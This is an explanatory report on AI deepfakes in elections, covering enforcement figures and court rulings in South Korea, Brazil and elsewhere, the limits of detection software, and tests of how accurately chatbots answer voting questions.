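News reports call these items videos, posts or materials. Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election*, attributes the 2024 and 2025 figures to the interior ministry and describes them as counts of materials detected online. The number detected can differ from the number removed because officials can detect a post without requesting its deletion, and a platform can leave a post up after receiving a request.

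### From requests to convictions

Very few of the requests led to action against a person. The table shows the numbers for the 2026 local elections.

| Step | Number | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|
| Commission asks a site to delete a post | 10,319 | 27 May |
| Commission issues a warning | 32 | 20 May |
| Commission asks for an investigation | 1 | 20 May |
| Commission files a criminal complaint | 2 | 20 May |
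| Police investigate a person over deepfake campaigning | 87 | 3 December |
| Police refer a person for prosecution | 26 | 3 December |

*Deepfakes, real votes* describes the commission's warnings, complaints and request for an investigation as responses to deliberate or malicious cases. By the same date the commission had made 8,832 deletion requests, so it took one of these steps for about every 250 posts. A single person may have written many of the posts, but that does not fully explain the gap. In most cases officials evidently wanted the post removed and had no interest in its author.

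The police count includes cases that the commission's does not. Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* reports that by election day police had dealt with 51 people in 32 deepfake cases. Sixteen cases involved altered video, 15 altered images and one an altered voice. Two weeks earlier, the commission had sent police only three cases. Either it referred many more at the end of the campaign, or most police cases came from other sources, such as complaints by rival candidates.

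The final police figures appeared on 4 December 2026, the day after the deadline for bringing charges over the election. Police investigated 8,192 people for election offences of all kinds and referred 2,583 of them, or 32 per cent (최, 2026, *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*). They referred a similar share, 30 per cent, of the people they investigated over deepfakes. In the 2025 presidential election, they had referred only three of the 26 people investigated over deepfakes.

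Deepfake cases still account for about 1% of the people investigated. Police investigated 2,546 people for smears and false claims, mostly spread by older methods, and 1,906 for gifts and vote-buying.

The best-documented case began in Ulsan, a city in the south-east. A man seeking the Democratic Party's nomination for district head posted a video styled as a news bulletin, which said *TIME* magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. AI had produced the story and the newsreader's face and voice. The commission filed a criminal complaint on 9 February 2026, and he withdrew from the race two weeks later.

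On 3 December the Ulsan District Court announced that it had fined a would-be candidate 2 million won (about US$1,400) over a video of this kind. The newspaper Segye Ilbo does not name the defendant, but the facts match. The fine is much lower than the statutory maximum, but it carries a larger penalty under Korean election law, which bars anyone fined 1 million won or more for an election offence from voting or standing for five years once the judgment is final.

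The commission filed its complaint almost a month before the 90-day ban began. It was the first complaint under a newer provision that punishes false claims more heavily when someone spreads them with a deepfake. The conviction therefore rests on the false claim, not on the ban on realistic AI material. That fits Open Net Korea's argument that the law could punish harmful deepfakes without banning true or labelled ones. One case cannot settle the question, though, because nobody has published how many of the 26 people referred in 2026 had said anything false.

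Headlines can also overstate the role of AI. Before the June vote, OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026) recorded allegations that a campaign for governor of Gyeongnam province had made deepfake videos to defame an opponent, possibly with help from public officials. In December prosecutors indicted ten people in the case. *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져* (정, 2026) reports that nine are charged with paying or taking money for making promotional videos and three with campaigning while public officials, with some facing both charges. On the charges reported so far, the case cannot be counted as a successful deepfake prosecution.

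### Why the rise does not measure harm

Requests rose 27-fold between 2024 and 2025, and part of that rise surely reflects more AI-generated content, not just more monitoring. Generative AI became cheaper and easier to use, and supporters could make a convincing clip at home in minutes. If extra staff alone explained the rise, and each monitor worked at the same speed, the commission's 2025 workforce of about 500 monitors would imply fewer than 20 in 2024, which seems too few for a national election.

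Officials did search hard, however. Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel* describes the 2025 operation, which combined a new special team with existing teams in 17 cities and provinces. For 2026 the commission set up a 440-member team six months before the vote and added detection software. The two staffing figures may not cover the same people. The government was also under pressure to show that it was acting. According to a government press release of 14 April, the prime minister met ministers to discuss fair elections more than a month earlier than usual because of AI fakes.

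The two totals are almost the same but cover periods of different lengths. The 2025 vote was a snap election, and full monitoring ran for eight weeks, from 9 April to 3 June. If nearly all of the 10,510 requests date from those weeks, the commission made about 190 a day. In 2026 the ban had been in force for twelve weeks by 27 May, which works out at about 120 requests a day. On this measure, the daily rate fell by about a third.

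The number of deepfakes in the commission's records depends on what the law prohibits. Before the 2022 local elections, some People Power Party candidates used an AI avatar of Yoon Suk Yeol, then president, to make it look as though he endorsed them. That is a better example of a deceptive deepfake than much of what officials now remove, but the law had no penalty for it, and the commission's figures for the two 2022 elections include no deepfakes. The count rose to 388 because parliament later passed a law on deepfakes.

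The rule currently covers a lot of material that doesn't mislead anyone about anything important. *Deepfakes, real votes* reports commission staff as saying that people often ask why they interfere with posts made simply out of fan support. A flattering clip of a candidate dancing and a forged confession of bribery each add one to the enforcement total, provided both look real. If 200 supporters upload the same fake clip and officials ask for each copy to be removed, the total rises by 200.

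### Slow removals and lawful posts

Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports that officials flagged 251,379 posts across the four national elections of 2022 to 2025, according to data the commission gave to Jung Heeyong, an opposition member of parliament. About 70 per cent broke the rules on publishing opinion polls, and only 4 per cent were deepfakes.

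Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post, and foreign platforms took 13.6 days. The official campaign for a local election lasts about two weeks, so a typical post that officials flagged on a foreign platform on the first day would have stayed up until roughly polling day. These averages cover every type of violation, and platforms may treat a deepfake of a candidate as more urgent than an old poll.

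Another 11,105 posts were still online when Jung released the data, 8,338 of them on Facebook and Instagram. Jung treats these as illegal posts that platforms have failed to remove. Some may be illegal, but a removal request is based only on the commission's opinion, and platforms are occasionally right to refuse.

South Korea's Supreme Court dealt with a dispute over removing online posts in *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025). On 13 April 2020, two days before a general election, the Daejeon election commission told the operator of an online community for women to delete three posts, citing a rule against insulting a sex or region while campaigning. The operator sued, and a high court sided with the commission.

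The Supreme Court went through the posts one at a time and found none of them illegal under that rule:

- One urged readers to vote for right-wing parties and contained crude insults, but the sexual ones concerned the site's own members and the speakers in some videos, not a party or candidate.
- Another attacked a news outlet for singling out two women from a long list of candidates with criminal records.
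- The last raged at an unidentified man who had thrown a stone at a party member out campaigning.

The judges held that an insult's content must itself relate directly to a party or candidate. They sent the case back to the high court in December 2025, five years and eight months after the election.

None of these posts was a deepfake, and applying the rule involved takes more judgment than deciding whether AI made a video. The case still shows that the commission's requests can be wrong and that a correction can come too late to help. Most people whose post is removed will not spend five years in court, so the number of successful lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

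### Brazil's ruling on obvious fakes

Brazil's enforcement record consists mostly of court judgments, which show less about scale than South Korea's counts but make clear what the rule covers. Before the 2024 municipal elections, Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, posted a TikTok video that used AI to alter the voices and images of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo so that each appeared to endorse him. A judge fined Leitão R$15,000. The regional electoral court cancelled the fine because it did not believe that such a video could help or harm a candidacy.

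Leitão's lawyers argued that the video was plainly a joke with crude editing, that Brazil's Supreme Court protects satire and exaggeration, and that regional courts had treated only realistic content as deepfakes. They also argued that the ban on deepfakes should apply only to content that could upset the balance of an election, because the ban is a paragraph within an article about false content that poses that danger.

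The TSE rejected all of this unanimously on 8 May 2026. It held in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026) that the ban is "objective", meaning that manipulating the content for electoral purposes violates it even without proof that the content could mislead a voter. The court restored the fine.

The court did not decide whether a violation requires intent to deceive. The ban still covers only content used to help or harm a candidacy, and the court did not need to look for that purpose in a video that a candidate had posted on his own profile. A harder case would be one in which a stranger made the same clip to mock celebrity endorsements.

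Brazil's rule is now stricter than South Korea's in one respect, because it covers even obviously absurd clips. The Korean ban applies to material that is hard to tell from reality, so such clips can escape it. Brazilian judges don't have to argue about how gullible voters are, but the rule also punishes a joke that probably fooled very few people.

The judgment cites two earlier rulings by single TSE judges. One upheld a fine over a video in which Donald Trump appeared to back a local coalition in São Paulo state. The other, in a case from Pernambuco, confirmed that an altered Instagram video was illegal. All three cases arose from the 2024 municipal elections, and at least two involved a fake endorsement. None involved a forged scandal on the eve of the vote, the example that defenders of bans usually give.

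The Fortaleza fine became final 19 months after the election, which Leitão had won. Using a test meant to be objective did not speed up the penalty, because the parties spent most of that time arguing over whether the test was objective. Such a test may still help judges order removals faster during a campaign.

The ruling came five months before the October 2026 general election, in which campaigns also faced the new silence period around the vote. In July, TSE (2026) reported a speech in which Dias Toffoli, one of the court's judges, warned that politicians would lose their seats over abuses of AI. He said Brazilian judges can order removals without waiting for a complaint, and the rules ban using bots to boost posts even if the posts are true.

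In a speech, Toffoli described the window as a ban on all content that AI had made or modified, which is broader than the written resolution. A campaign that followed the speech would have deleted lawful material, and those deletions would not appear in enforcement records.

### Ireland, Taiwan and Canada

A fake video in Ireland was much closer to the kind that Brazil's window is meant to stop. A few days before the presidential election of 24 October 2025, a video on Facebook imitated a bulletin by RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and reported that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Connolly denounced it and complained to the Electoral Commission, the media regulator contacted Meta, and Meta took the video down. Connolly won by a wide margin.

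The video could have lost Connolly many votes without changing the result, because her lead was so large. She could refute the claim simply by appearing in public, and every newsroom in the country knew within minutes that it was false. A forged private conversation would have been much harder to disprove in three days.

Prosecutors in Taiwan used ordinary criminal law against a man in his sixties who spread an AI-made picture on Facebook showing a candidate for mayor of Taipei beside a naked woman and drugs. 서울신문's *시장 후보가 나체 여성과 마약을?* (2026) reports that prosecutors treated it as aggravated defamation, suspended the prosecution for two years and ordered him to attend ten law classes. The candidate had filed the complaint and accepted the settlement. The outcome came before the November election and was quicker than in the Ulsan or Fortaleza case, though the man was presumably easy to find.

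Elections Canada's *Report on the 45th General Election of April 28, 2025* (2025) contains one of the few official statements about effects. Its foreword states that the agency, working with security bodies throughout the campaign, found no interference that affected how the election ran. The foreword also expresses deep regret that some voters in Nunavik, in northern Quebec, could not vote because polling places did not open as planned, and this admission makes the finding on interference a little more credible.

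The Canadian finding concerns the administration of the vote, such as whether people got to the right polling place and whether officials counted correctly, though it is often read more broadly. It is not specific to AI, and it does not address whether false material changed anyone's mind about a party. An electoral authority can judge how the vote was administered from its own operations, but it has no special means of telling whether voters were persuaded.

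### The 2024 incident database

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, built a database of generative AI incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. It found incidents in 80 per cent of those countries (IPIE, 2025). Nine in ten incidents involved making content such as audio, images or posts, and the panel classed 69 per cent as harmful.

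The database draws on media reports, so it reflects what journalists noticed and chose to cover. A fake in a small language or a closed chat group would seldom appear in it, while an embarrassing video of a president could be widely covered. The panel uses "harmful" for incidents that were portrayed that way, and concedes that measuring AI's effect on a particular election remains difficult. The data are two years old, and the tools have become far better since.

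Candidates and parties produced 25 per cent of the incidents in the database and foreign actors 20 per cent, while 46 per cent had no known source. Brazil's heaviest penalty, the loss of a candidacy or office, can apply only to candidates and parties. Criminal prosecution requires a suspect whom police can identify and reach. For the incidents with no known source, removing the material was the only measure that could have worked, which may explain why South Korea has thousands of removal requests and so few defendants.

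### What better records would show

Three further numbers would tell the public much more than another total of deletion requests.

The first is reach, meaning how many people saw a post before it came down. The AI picture of a man resembling Cho Kuk had thousands of views by the time it was exposed, a small number in a country with more than 40 million voters. If the commission had view counts and grouped copies of the same clip together, it could tell whether its 10,510 requests concerned a few widely seen fakes or thousands of posts that hardly anyone saw. It could then assign its staff to the widely seen fakes.

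Response time needs to cover two delays, the first from when a post goes up to when officials find it and the second from their request to its deletion. The commission needs better searching if the first delay is longer, but if the second is longer, it needs platforms to act faster, and more monitors would achieve little. Jung's published averages cover only deletion and mix deepfakes with opinion polls.

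An independent panel could estimate how many posts were wrongly removed by examining a random sample. If it looked at 300 of the 10,510 deleted posts and judged 15 of them lawful, the true share would probably lie between 3 and 8 per cent, or roughly 320 to 850 posts. The panel would need copies, so officials would have to save each post before asking for its deletion. The commission could cite a low rate as evidence in defence of its work, or learn from a high one which part of the rule its staff were misreading.

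An outside panel also matters because these figures come from the organisation whose work they describe. *Data manipulation found at 30 election commissions* (Yoon, 2026) reports that a special counsel found falsified turnout entries at 30 South Korean election commissions during the June 2026 vote. Nothing links those entries to the deepfake counts, but after such a finding a commission can hardly ask the public to accept its other numbers without outside checks.

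Even with complete records, commissions could not tell how many votes a fake changed. Researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see it, and the platforms hold the data on who saw what. Commissions could still use reach and response time to check whether they usually act before most people have seen a post, which is the main thing a removal can achieve.

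## Software that searches for deepfakes

The UK's Electoral Commission tested software that searched for deepfakes day and night around the elections of 7 May 2026, so that officials could find fakes and act on them early. South Korea's government built its own detector for the local elections there four weeks later. The Philippine electoral commission had used a commercial monitoring service in 2025.

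### The British pilot

International IDEA describes a pilot in three parts. A detection tool checked whether material was fake. A monitoring tool scanned social media for stories that were spreading and for groups of accounts pushing the same material. An "evidence locker" stored whatever the software flagged, with data about each post, for the police, other regulators or the commission's own election reports.

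The commission worked with the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), an innovation unit in the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and several private companies ran the technology. ACE also runs the government's competition for detection tools. Teams in the 2024 round used a synthetic database of over two million items, according to ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the deepfake detection challenge showcase* (2024). The 2026 round combined benchmark tests with a live event in January, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. That month Vijay Rangarajan, the commission's chief executive, told a House of Commons committee that only some of the tools worked and that the commission was redoing part of ACE's testing before choosing.

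Rangarajan expected the system to start in March. On 21 April he told another House of Commons committee that it had started the previous week, about three weeks before polling day. It covered England, Scotland and Wales and was due to run until mid-June.

The software gave each suspicious item a confidence score, and a human analyst reviewed it before the commission acted. If a video gave false information about the election itself, such as a candidate's withdrawal, the commission planned to contradict it in public and ask the platform to remove it. If it showed a candidate saying something they had never said, the commission would alert the candidate or party and might ask for removal. The commission could also refer possible crimes to the police, or say nothing, because a public denial sometimes draws more attention to a fake.

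This process cannot force a platform to act, because the commission lacks the takedown powers it has asked for. In an interview with Eichler (2026) in *Fighting the Fakes*, Rangarajan described a modest role for the commission, which would alert the right organisations, preserve the evidence and give the public accurate information.

The commission hoped to learn how big the threat was and whether to make the system permanent. Rangarajan also told MPs that the commission had been unable to come up with a legal provision against deepfakes for the government to adopt, and that the pilot might help. He said the commission would drop the system if it did not work, which is a healthy attitude to a trial, but he did not say what result would count as failure. When Eichler raised the pilot's evaluation, Rangarajan pointed to the actions the commission would take, such as correcting false claims.

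### Three million posts

Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that Rangarajan gave the main results at a panel during the Conservative Party's conference in October 2026. The software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147 items. Analysts found ten of them "really quite misleading", and the commission referred those to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said the ten items had no great effect.

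About one flag in fifteen therefore led to a referral. Some of the other 137 may have been AI-made jokes or fakes that broke no rule, rather than mistakes by the software. Rangarajan did not say how many of the 147 were fake, or how many fakes the software missed. The commission could have estimated how many it missed by hiding a few hundred known fakes among the posts and counting how many the software found.

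The total of 147 flags is surprisingly small. A detector that wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of three million posts would have produced 30,000 flags. The system must either have used a very strict cut-off or have discarded most posts before checking them for fakery, perhaps because they were plain text or unrelated to the elections. A strict cut-off gives analysts fewer posts to review but misses more fakes.

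The ten deepfakes are the ones that met the commission's own threshold for action, and there were certainly more political deepfakes in circulation. In January the MP Emily Darlington told Rangarajan about 73 TikTok accounts that combined real news footage with AI-made audio of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing invented policies. The accounts had posted more than 6,000 videos since the previous May, including 197 in one week of December. At that weekly rate they would have posted roughly 1,600 during an eight-week pilot, ten times as many as the software flagged. But Starmer was not a candidate in May 2026, and Rangarajan said the commission could not get involved in "pure campaign information".

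Surveys can't reliably show how many voters have seen deepfakes either. *Big Tech is failing our democracy* (Monaghan, 2026) reports a survey after the May elections in England in which one in ten people said they had seen a deepfake. Cooke (2026) reports a poll in which 16 per cent said they had come across political deepfakes more than five times. The two polls must have sampled or questioned people very differently, and both miss voters who saw a deepfake and believed it was real.

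For future elections, Rangarajan wants the commission to warn a candidate within three hours of a fake appearing, because he thinks a fake takes about that long to go viral. The false video of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal in Ireland got several hundred thousand views in three days. An MP who had visited Romania's electoral authority said its process took 24 hours from report to removal, and that it received thousands of reports on some days.

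A faster warning is useful even if the platform does nothing, because the candidate can respond at once. Platforms often do nothing. Researchers reported 85 posts as disinformation during Ireland's 2025 presidential election, and the platforms acted on 13, according to The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026). Monaghan describes an AI-made video in which a Scottish Labour councillor appeared to make inflammatory remarks about refugees. Meta argued that the video did not need a label and left it online until the company's Oversight Board ordered its removal.

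### South Korea's detector

South Korea's interior ministry developed its detector with the National Forensic Service, the state forensic laboratory. Ahn reports that the detector runs a "global" analysis of the flow of the whole video and, at the same time, a "local" search for traces of manipulation in particular areas, such as faces.

The combination makes sense because there are two common ways to make a fake. When someone puts a new face on real footage, most of each frame is genuine and the evidence is mostly around the face. An entirely AI-generated video has no join between real and false parts, so the software has to look for oddities in how the whole scene moves.

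The ministry said the model was about 92 per cent accurate in validation. At least in Ahn's account, it did not say how many clips it tested, where they came from or what share were fake. Without those details, the figure is weak evidence of how the model would perform during a campaign.

Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the Election, Fake News Using AI Will Be Severely Punished* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the justice minister, Jung Sung-ho, said the program could identify deepfake videos immediately. He also said the election commission, police and prosecutors were ready to act on its detections and delete the content. The ministry planned to use the program in the June elections and gradually widen its use with other agencies. The removal totals for those elections do not separate posts the program found from those that monitors or rival campaigns found, so its contribution is unknown.

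Detection software can estimate whether AI made a clip, but under the 90-day ban somebody still has to decide whether the clip is campaigning and whether it looks real. A program that finds traces of alteration may also flag a photograph that a supporter legally edited by hand.

### Monitoring in the Philippines

The social listening platform that the Philippine commission, COMELEC, used in 2025 can alert an official to a popular video, but somebody then has to check whether the video is real.

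COMELEC claims that the monitoring reduced the spread of harmful narratives, but International IDEA gives no figures for this, and it would be hard to prove. Most viral posts fade within days whether or not anyone intervenes, so a fall in shares after an official acts is weak evidence that the action worked. COMELEC would need to compare the posts it acted on with similar posts it missed. It could probably still do this if the supplier kept the data.

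### Laboratory scores and real clips

A detector usually does best on clips that resemble its training data. Laboratory clips tend to be clean files made with known tools. Social media platforms compress clips, and users may crop them, add captions or film them off another screen. The forger may also have used a generator newer than the detector.

Detectors perform much worse on deepfakes found online than on older test sets. Deepfake-Eval-2024, published in 2025 by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested leading open-source detectors on video, audio and images that had circulated online during 2024. It measured the area under the curve, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Compared with older test sets, the score fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, so a detector that had scored near 1 would now be close to guessing. Commercial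 detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. The same year, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University tested 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes.

Those clips are now two years old, and both the forgers' tools and the detectors have improved since. The UK government has begun its own framework to test leading detectors against real-world threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, according to *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. A detector that does well on fraudulent phone calls may still do badly on a noisy recording of a council candidate in a pub.

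Ordinary chatbots are a poor substitute for detection software. The Brennan Center tested popular ones between February and August 2026, and most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Developers did not build them as detectors, but a voter or a small campaign is much more likely to have a chatbot than a forensic tool.

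At the end of November 2026, British ministers rejected calls for a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians because there was no "reliable" way to know what is real online, according to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the Korean justice minister's claim that deepfakes can be identified immediately.

Labels attached to a file could avoid some of the problem by recording where an image came from and any changes made to it. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told MPs in January that such labels could be realistic on social media within a few years. They would help a broadcaster prove that its footage is genuine, but would do less for a passer-by who records a candidate on an old phone.

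### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a commission scans 100,000 clips, of which 500 are fake. If its tool catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine clips, it will flag 450 fakes and 4,975 genuine clips.

- It catches 450 of the 500 fakes and misses 50.
- It also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 genuine clips.
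- Of its 5,425 flags, only 450 are fakes, which is about 8 per cent.

If the developers had tested this tool on a set that was half fake, they could have advertised it as 92.5 per cent accurate, almost the same as the Korean figure. Tools with the same advertised accuracy can also give very different results in use. The second and third tools below would both score 92 per cent on the same set.

| Fakes caught | Genuine clips wrongly flagged | Total flags from 100,000 clips | Share of flags that are fake |
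|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5,425 | 8% |
| 99% | 15% | 15,420 | 3% |
| 85% | 1% | 1,420 | 30% |

The third tool would suit a commission best. It misses more fakes than the others, but staff could check its 1,420 flags much more carefully than 15,420. Accuracy is a bad guide here, since a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.5 per cent of these clips correctly. A commission choosing a detector should ask the supplier for the first two columns of the table, measured on clips from real platforms.

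In the British case, analysts thought ten of the 147 flags serious enough to refer, or about 7 per cent. That figure is close to the 8 per cent in the example but measures something different, since the 8 per cent is the share of flags that are fake.

### Human review and wrong accusations

Someone has to check the flags. At ten minutes each, 5,425 flags would take about 904 hours, or 113 eight-hour working days. A commission with five or six analysts could do that in a month, but not in the last 48 hours of a campaign, when a fake is most dangerous.

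Having an analyst review the flagged clips is also not enough. An analyst who judges nine clips in ten correctly would confirm 405 of the 450 fakes, but would also label about 498 of the 4,975 genuine clips as fake. More than half of the clips flagged by the software and confirmed by the analyst would be genuine.

Analysts need evidence from outside the clip, such as the original recording, other footage of the same event or an account from the person who filmed the clip. The British plan relies on close contact with candidates and parties. Asking the candidate is quick, but a denial proves little.

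The Electoral Commission's scan covered faked audio of candidates making offensive remarks, where a wrong accusation would do the most damage. A genuine leaked recording sounds much the same. If the commission told the press two days before the vote that a genuine recording was a deepfake, it would help the candidate, discredit whoever published the recording and keep true information from voters. Its correction would probably come after polling day. Eichler similarly argues that a false positive could itself become harmful misinformation. Sarah Mackie, the commission's head in Scotland, said officials would inform the public about a hoax but acknowledged that the software could not always give complete certainty, according to Briefly's *Software tackling deepfakes to be piloted for Scottish and Welsh elections*.

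The risk is much smaller for false claims about the election itself. A commission knows, or can find out in minutes, whether a candidate has withdrawn or a polling station has moved, so it can say that a claim is false without deciding how the video was made. Someone had to notice the Connolly video, the example that British officials cite most, but refuting it did not require a detector. For a disputed recording of a private conversation, a commission would do better to tell the candidate and leave public judgement to people with more time and evidence.

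### Scanning political speech

In the British pilot, a state body searched millions of posts during an election campaign. People who know that officials are watching may say less, and the harshest critics of the authorities have the most reason to hold back. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has a committee of outside advisers on disinformation. In an October 2026 report, the committee warned that overreacting to disinformation might be a greater threat than disinformation itself, though that passage does not mention the pilot (Online Information Advisory Committee, 2026).

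As safeguards, the commission announced the scan before the vote, ran it for a limited period, had a person review every flag and left removal to the platforms. Rangarajan told MPs that people have a right to be wrong and make things up. He also said the commission would not try to find out who was behind a fake, mainly because that takes too long. A further benefit is that officials do not learn the identities of ordinary users.

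These limits make the British scan much less threatening than the Korean system, where a detection can lead to deletion and a criminal case. Nobody has measured whether either system made people post less. Parts of the British design are still broader than its purpose requires. The monitoring tool was meant to study how narratives affect public sentiment about campaigns, which goes well beyond finding fake videos. The evidence locker could hold material from people who did nothing wrong, since analysts referred only ten of the 147 flagged items. The Electoral Commission's launch statement includes no retention period for the rest. The Home Office's role is also awkward, because it answers to a minister whose party was contesting the same elections.

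Rangarajan himself doubts that the commission is the right place for large-scale monitoring and thinks others could do it better. One model is Full Fact, an independent British fact-checking charity, which spent more than 450 hours monitoring the 2024 general election and used its own AI tools to analyse 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts. By October 2026 AI-made falsehoods were nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checked, according to its *What’s the harm?* (2026). A charity can be wrong too, but people can ignore it more easily than a regulator that can refer them to the police. The commission could take reports from several such groups and limit its public statements to election facts it can verify itself. If it keeps the scanner, it could delete items within days of analysts clearing them and drop the study of public sentiment.

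## Chatbots as a source of voting information

A chatbot can give a voter the wrong polling date without anyone intending to deceive them. Developers train language models on text from the past, but registration deadlines, identification rules and candidate lists change from one election to the next. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. This helps with recent changes, but the answer can still be wrong if the page the search finds is wrong or out of date.

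Voter ID rules are a typical example of what a chatbot can get wrong. Voters in Scotland must show photo ID at a UK general election but not at a Scottish Parliament election, so a chatbot that repeated the 2024 general election rule for the Scottish election in May 2026 would have been wrong. Someone without a passport or driving licence who believed that answer might have stayed at home.

Electoral commissions are unlikely to notice when a chatbot gives a voter wrong information. Their monitoring software searches public posts, but Robinson (2026) points out in *A Scottish Post* that a chatbot's answer reaches one person in private and leaves no public record. Platforms also have no post to take down.

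### Demos's test in Scotland

On 27 March 2026, about six weeks before the Scottish Parliament election, the British think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Grok, the companion chatbot Replika, and the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. According to Robinson, the researchers asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies. They judged 55.6 per cent of the answers entirely accurate, 25.3 per cent partly accurate, and 8.75 per cent entirely inaccurate. The remaining tenth or so were presumably refusals or answers too vague to mark.

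Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* (2026) lists chatbot errors including the wrong election day, wrong information about ID, a candidate who did not exist, and two invented scandals, one about expenses and one about nepotism. A commission can publish the correct date and ID rule in advance, but it cannot anticipate and deny every scandal a chatbot might invent.

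Errors appeared in 56.4 per cent of Replika's answers, 46.2 per cent of ChatGPT's, 21.8 per cent of Gemini's and 9 per cent of Grok's. Robinson gives no rate for AI Overviews. The percentages fit 78 answers per system better than 75 (36 wrong answers out of 78 is 46.2 per cent), so the number of questions may be slightly off. Few people would ask Replika about an election. The average error rate for the other three is 26 per cent, compared with the 34.1 per cent Demos reported overall.

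BBC Wales tested six chatbots using fictional voters a few days before the Welsh parliamentary election of 7 May and found similar mistakes. Robinson reports that Gemini suggested a member who had died in 2025, and Claude wrongly said that the leader of Plaid Cymru had stepped down.

### Tests before the American midterms

American researchers ran larger tests before the elections of 3 November 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is the most detailed study. It was written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. In June the study tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Each model answered twenty questions about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers.

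Fifteen of the questions for each state covered ordinary matters such as registration, ID and postal voting. The researchers wrote full answers from official sources before marking anything. They then used a language model to look for possible errors, and seven analysts assigned the final codes.

In English, 71 per cent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 per cent got the main point right but left out a detail that could get a ballot rejected or a voter turned away, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. If errors were independent, a voter who asked three questions would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one outdated or wrong answer.

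The other five questions for each state contained false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines. The models handled these much better, and none endorsed the claims more than 4 per cent of the time. This may be because fact-checkers have written a lot about well-known fraud myths, while a county's rule on postal ballots may appear on only one official page.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, so the error rates are probably higher than the national average. They also asked each question only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time.

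*AI and Elections* (2026), by the American pro-democracy organisation States United, reports errors in 6.9 per cent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 answers in January and February 2026. The later round covered three states instead of six, and at least 79 of its answers could hardly have been wrong because Google had begun to return only a list of links. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers about races for governor, which States United classed as incomplete, not inaccurate.

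Omissions also made chatbots look more accurate when the Washington Post asked six of them for voter guides to addresses in every American county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that 48 per cent of the guides did not name the voter's congressional district, and that 22 per cent of the rest named the wrong one. About 11 per cent of all the guides therefore gave the wrong House of Representatives race, and only about 41 per cent named the right district. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest mistakes, but only because they usually gave no district.

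Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, tested seven chatbot services in October for a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR, reports that 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used a developers' interface. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar.

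The table compares the three tests that have published results for individual systems. A dash means the test did not cover the system or accounts of the test give no rate for it.

| System | Demos, March: answers with an error | De la Fuente and colleagues, June: English answers wrong, outdated or incomplete | IFPG, October: voting answers wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46% | 11% | One in ten |
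| Gemini | 22% | 16% | – |
| Grok | 9% | 34% | – |
| Claude | – | 36% | One in three |
| Copilot | – | – | One in four |
| Meta AI | – | 39% | – |
| DeepSeek | – | About 36% | – |
| Replika | 56% | – | – |

ChatGPT did badly in March and best of all in June, while Grok did well in March and badly in June. A commission that had recommended Grok to voters because of the March result would therefore have had reason to reconsider by the summer. In March, Demos asked about local candidates, while the June test asked mostly about procedures. The model versions probably differed too, but the accounts of the Demos test do not give them.

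OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all released newer models since June. The October tests may have included some of them, but the press accounts name the products but not the versions, so readers cannot tell from them whether the newest models do better. De la Fuente and colleagues published their questions, so anyone could update the answer key and test the current models.

### What voters say they use and see

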